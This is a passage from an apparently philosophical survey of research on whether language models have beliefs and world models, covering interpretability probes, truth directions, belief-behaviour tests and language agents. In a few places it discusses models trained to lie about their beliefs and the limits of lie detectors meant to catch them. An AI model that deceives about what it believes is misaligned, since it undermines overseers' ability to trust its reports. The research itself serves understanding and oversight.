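Some engineers avoid the question of whether a network has a model by building one in. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) describes systems such as Dreamer, which learn to predict what will happen next and use imagined sequences to choose actions. Such a system clearly uses its model, but the paper notes that the learned states need not have a clear causal or semantic interpretation. Claims about "world models" are also hard to compare because, according to *An Introduction to World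 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators.

### Words a model is ready to use

A language model can also have explicit states that are nothing like a map. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for contents that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the activation pattern that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then see which words were active inside the model while it worked on something else.

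For example, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three models and 70 per cent in the other two. Swapping the hidden step worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model identified the animal first, and that the swaps did not work merely because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8".

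In another experiment, on planning, the model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". Before it wrote the second line, a representation of "fight" was active inside it, and it ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of "light", the line ended with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending was affecting the words that led up to it.

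Two further experiments show that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. In both, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in both tasks, but it affected the model's output only in the first.

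In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. The researchers found no numbers active in verbalizable form, and exchanging numbers in that form did not change where the lines broke. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and exchanging them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases, but someone using only this method would have missed it in the first.

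Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these contents to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with deliberately. They resemble explicit knowledge in the psychologist's sense, because the model can report them. Many also seem explicit in the basic sense. "Spider" has its own vehicle, which the model can use directly to find the number of legs. The same pattern can also serve several purposes. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" one made the model give China's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength.

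This does not show that the model thinks in words. The researchers searched for patterns that correspond to single words, so anything they found would be word-like. A set of active words also lacks grammar. "John", "girl" and "loves" could all be active whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John, so something else in the model must represent who loves whom.

### A character's belief and the facts

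A language model that reads a story has to represent what the characters believe as well as what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models correctly answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's actual colour. One possible explanation is that the models label each colour as belief or reality.

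A linear probe seems to confirm this guess, since in one model it could tell perfectly from the activations for each colour word whether the colour was what Anna believed or what was true. But Steele and colleagues also found the small part of the activations that controls which colour the model names. Copying this part from a story about another colour changed the answer to that colour. A part identified using only questions about belief worked 87 to 95 per cent as well for questions about reality, and vice versa. The models therefore have a general place for the colour, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, and it does not separate belief from fact.

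The separation depends on another part of the activations, at the end of the question, called a router. Suppose a model would answer "red" about Anna's cup. Inserting the router from a story in which Ben believes that a hat is green changes the answer to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green", so the router does not carry a colour. The switch to Anna's belief happened in every test, and the router for facts worked equally well in the other direction. The two routers are largely separate, since each was mostly ineffective in place of the other.

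Inserting foreign activations can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so Steele and colleagues also removed each router during normal operation. In the model OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for beliefs reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the router for facts reduced those about facts from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the routers, though the stories follow a few simple templates and one of the secondary controls failed in some models.

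The arrangement is somewhat like a sentence, in which "Anna believes that" and "the cup is blue" are separate parts that can combine with others. It is less like the inset labelled "according to Cathy" that a map theorist might add to a map, because the same slot supplies the colour whether the question is about the character or the world. But the slot and the routers are continuous patterns of activity, and Steele and colleagues warn against treating them as discrete symbols. Their main stories also involve only one property of one object. Researchers could test whether the models represent Anna's beliefs in a map-like way by using a story in which she is wrong about where the peak is, editing its position in her beliefs, and seeing whether her direction to the oasis changes too.

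## Whether language models have beliefs (2022–2026)

A language model can keep track of Anna's belief about the cup without having any beliefs of its own. At each step, it only produces probabilities for the next word or part of a word. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model therefore doesn't really know anything, and contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, replied that this argument confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Natural selection favours reproduction, not true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

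Whether a language model has beliefs is a question for experiments, but which experiments are relevant depends on what belief is. A representationalist will look inside the model for a state that has the right content and guides the output. An interpretationist will check how well we can predict the model's answers by ascribing beliefs to it. A dispositionalist will ask how the model would behave in a wide range of situations.

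### Reading truth from activations

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement it had just processed was true. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, training each probe on five subjects and testing it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, and their probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

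They then changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had judged 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific statements correctly got only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones right, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised this to only 53 to 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones.

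Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed a method that does not require anyone to label statements as true or false. Their probe reads the activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives each a number between 0 and 1. If we call these numbers *p* and *q*, training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term requires the two numbers to add to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from always giving 0.5. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. But a probe that gives 0.99 to every plain statement and 0.01 to every negated one gets the same low penalty, although it is right only about half the time. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this and often reported accuracy above 80 per cent.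 When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements, however, accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, and the probes had usually just learned to detect negation.

They also doubted that better training sets would fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe might therefore detect what most people believe. Requiring the numbers to add up to 1 does not help, because the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. Researchers could include popular misconceptions, but that would not rule out every such property.

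Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his own predictions.

### Four standards for a belief

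In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out what a probe would have to find to detect a belief. They did not think Ramsey's method of measuring belief by choices between bets would work, because language models cannot collect their winnings and may not care about them. They proposed looking instead for an internal mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and whose tags help determine the output. They gave four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

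| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right on subjects the model should know about | Other properties coincide with truth in the test statements |
| Coherence | Tags fit together logically and survive rewording, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same one | "True and widely believed" can also be coherent |
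| Uniformity | One method of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and every other subject | A tag for popular opinion could be just as uniform |
| Use | The model relies on the tags to work out what to say | A model may use them to inform people or to deceive them, so it is hard to know what output to expect |

In one of their examples of use, a model has to advise somebody going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could edit the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the sentence as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag that the probe detects.

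Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts, belief does not require inner representations. They defend uniformity on practical grounds, because researchers could do little with a tag that took a different form for every topic.

The search for a tag that marks sentences as true also fits some representationalist views better than others. A sentence with such a tag is much like a sentence in Fodor's belief box. A map needs no tag, because putting a peak north of a river already represents it as being there. Researchers showed that the Othello network uses its representation of the board without finding a tag on the sentence "E6 is mine". If they never found a general marker of truth, that would count against a belief box but not against map-like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be worth studying how models represent possibilities as well as how they process sentences.

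### Better probes and unused information

Later probes have done better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, so a linear probe can detect whether a statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers that see only the wording. Probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly judged 97 per cent of statements about Spanish translations, while the classifiers correctly judged 49 per cent.

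When researchers trained a probe only on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and tested it on "*x* is smaller than *y*", it got 7 per cent right in one model and 55 per cent in a larger one. Guessing would have scored well above 7 per cent, so in the first model the probe must have been picking up a consistent pattern that led it to the wrong answer.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that may explain such reversals. They found that models represent truth along two dimensions, one of which depends on negation. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, the first of which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the same for plain statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot distinguish the two numbers. If it relies on the second, it will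 get every negated statement wrong, and if it relies equally on both, they will cancel out for negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to use the first.

*Social Priors* (2026) used this approach to find a general truth direction in one model and then applied it unchanged in 15 models. A true statement scored higher than a false one 94 to 100 per cent of the time. However, when the threshold let through only 1 per cent of false statements, the probe typically recognised just half of the true ones.

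These results make it more plausible that models meet the first three standards, at least for simple factual statements. The standard of use is harder to meet. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether negated statements were true. Yet before post-training, several models did not use this information when asked whether the statements were true; post-training corrected their answers.

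Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and post-training made these answers worse on average. If a belief has to guide what a system does, these answers suggest that the models represented who had written the texts without believing it, though the information could still affect other things the models do.

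To test lie detectors, researchers have also tried to train models to say the opposite of what they believe. This requires a way to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models and verified their hidden beliefs from the reasoning they wrote before answering. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities performed much worse on these models than on models whose prompts had led them to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning remained fairly accurate, partly because beliefs counted as verified only if they appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

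### Whether a log of thoughts would miss a map

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a more ambitious programme that would cover goals and degrees of belief as well as truth. Its central challenge, "thought logging", is to build a system that lists what another system believes and wants as it runs. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The task resembles Lewis's problem of working out what a person believes from the physical facts about them, but with an AI system researchers can know almost everything about the computation.

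Existing methods provide parts of such a log. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. But a list of concepts is not enough, Chalmers points out, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents killing humans or not killing them. Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

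Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on combining concepts by using separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another to match each name to its country. This let them read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The reasoning that models write before answering is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of how they reached the answer.

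Chalmers intends the programme to cover map-like states. He holds that it requires no language of thought, and he counts these states as "generalized propositional attitudes" because what they represent can be true or false. He also accepts that a log may need new notation for contents that no sentence can express.

Without such notation, Sam's map of the desert would be hard to log. The log would have to list the direction and distance from every landmark to every other, and everything else that follows from the map. Chalmers suggests keeping a log finite by including only active judgements, but if Sam is using the whole map, it is unclear which of its contents are active. A better log would contain a copy of the map.

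Existing probes are more likely than Chalmers's definitions to miss a map, because researchers have to choose each proposition in advance. They could read each proposition accurately and still not notice that the map as a whole was incoherent, as with the taxi network. To find out whether a model has one coherent map, researchers would also have to test how its contents fit together and change together.

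### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist can test for beliefs without looking inside the model at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the others. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In medicine, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
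- In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, the model read what one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
- In social science, the model read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the uncertain fact was, as a number, a range and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions on stated terms, with four versions of each of three framings. In one set of matching prompts, the model should:

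- screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise.

If *z* is the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick, the bet is worth accepting when 4*z* is greater than 1 − *z*, that is, when *z* is above 0.2. The other two prompts have the same threshold, so an agent that maximises expected utility should give matching answers to all three.

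Smolin and Wilder link belief to each yes-or-no decision by a formula:

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each case has its own *z*. Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases and are estimated from other cases. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. α and β together set the tipping point, and a larger β makes the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt. The table shows how two models with a tipping point of 0.2 would behave.

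| Degree of belief | Chance of "yes" if β = 2 | Chance of "yes" if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 75% | More than 99% |

The restriction to a simple formula is essential. Without it, one number could predict any behaviour, because its digits could encode all 16 answers.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on cases they had not used to estimate the formula. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible formula did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the numerical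 report alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

They then tested whether the predictions transferred to kinds of decision that they had not used for estimation. For this they put the tipping point stated in the prompt, τ, into the formula and used one α and one β throughout:

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

They could now estimate the formula from two framings or two domains and predict decisions in the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably.

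Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent framings of a decision, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it wasn't framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but that these may not be probabilities. Part of the scale is a convention, as with Zynda's rescaled beliefs, because the method uses the model's reported probabilities to fix *z*.

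These results are good evidence that ascribing beliefs to strong models helps predict what they do. They do not show what in the models underlies those beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. The model reads the case afresh for each of the 16 prompts and writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it presumably has no stored belief about this patient. Its answers agree because it assesses the same profile similarly each time, much as Remus derives what Romulus has stored.

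A simple formula for the risk of kidney disease, with an adjustable threshold, could also pass the test in the medical domain. The formula could not play Werewolf, and an interpretationist like Dennett would probably stress that the predictions work in a range of situations. But every case concerns a single yes-or-no fact, so the experiment does not test whether changing one belief changes others, which is where maps and lists of sentences differ.

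### Agents that write their beliefs down

A language model is easier to describe as a believer when it is part of a system that acts over time. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider "language agents", which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of memories in plain English. The program selects memories that seem relevant and passes them to the model, which writes a plan for the day.

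One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other inhabitants, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the inhabitant therefore has beliefs by Stalnaker's definition, and that a sentence in its file is the best candidate for the state of believing. An interpretationist should agree, since the conversations about the party would be hard to explain without the goal.

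Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism is more demanding because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on this view, language agents are at most borderline believers if they are not conscious. They reply that most theories do not make belief depend on consciousness, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious.

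The memory file is also an unusually literal belief box, because it contains sentences that the agent retrieves and acts on. But much of what the agent believes, if it believes anything, is not written there. Because of how the language model works, the agent takes for granted that guests cannot come to a party they have not heard about, and nobody had to write this in the file. A sentence that the program never retrieves guides nothing, like the one about water and wine that Kaye's former Christian still had in his head.

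Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem for the dispositionalist case. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not mention it when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". An agent that believed the tower was in Rome should be disposed to use this information in both answers. Other researchers have found that models' stated confidence does not match their choices.

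Defenders of fragmentation point out that people can be inconsistent in similar ways, because information may be available to them for one purpose and not for another. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a model can treat everything in a prompt as evidence, including the wording of a question. Two answers may therefore differ because the model had different evidence rather than because it lacked a stable belief.

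Both replies could excuse almost any inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder's transfer tests are more convincing because they predicted how a model would respond to framings not used for estimation. These results, together with the smaller framing effects in strong models, suggest that inconsistency is a better objection to ascribing beliefs to weak models than to language models in general. However, the tests covered single decisions, and long-running agents might be less consistent.

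### The model, the conversation or the character

If there are beliefs in these systems, it is not obvious what has them. One candidate is the trained model, whose fixed connection strengths are used in many conversations at once. Another is the instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. A third is the character, or persona, that the model adopts.

Smolin and Wilder compared the first two candidates. They had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then continued each piece five times to get a probability. About half the variation between answers to the same case depended on which reasoning came before them. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces, but those still predicted one another to some extent.

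This gives some reason to ascribe different beliefs to different instances, while treating what they share as beliefs of the model. A person may also reach different conclusions about a patient on two different days, and nobody would count two believers. But that person can compare the two lines of thought, as Lewis did when he put together his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. A language model cannot compare two of its conversations unless somebody copies text from one to the other.

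*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns from text to produce many characters. In this account, post-training then selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", which has its own beliefs and values.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that changing the character a model plays changes its activations as well as the wording of its answers. They told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell in the activations on two scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. In the main model, the two scales were unrelated without an instruction (a correlation of .02). With either character, words nearer that character's end of the political scale were also nearer the good end of the other scale (correlations of .75 for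 the liberal and .79 for the conservative).

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth on uncontroversial statements, without assigning the model a character. When they used the same probes on controversial statements, the truth ratings slanted towards the politics of whichever character the model was playing. If these probes detect belief, the belief seems to belong at least partly to the character.

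But the model might only be keeping track of what a conservative would say, just as it keeps track of Anna's belief without losing track of the cup's real colour. One could test this by checking whether facts that a character denies still affect the model's behaviour while it plays that character.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes and found that many could not reliably detect falsehoods, especially when comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This does not show that the models had lost track of the facts. As in the Othello network, the information might be there in a form that these probes cannot read.

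Language agents add another candidate, because their memories outlast any one conversation. Suppose engineers kept the memory file of the Smallville resident who planned the party but connected it to a different language model. The agent would still have its sentences about the party, but it might no longer make the same assumptions about parties or guests. Whether it would still be the same believer depends on how much of what it believed was in the file.
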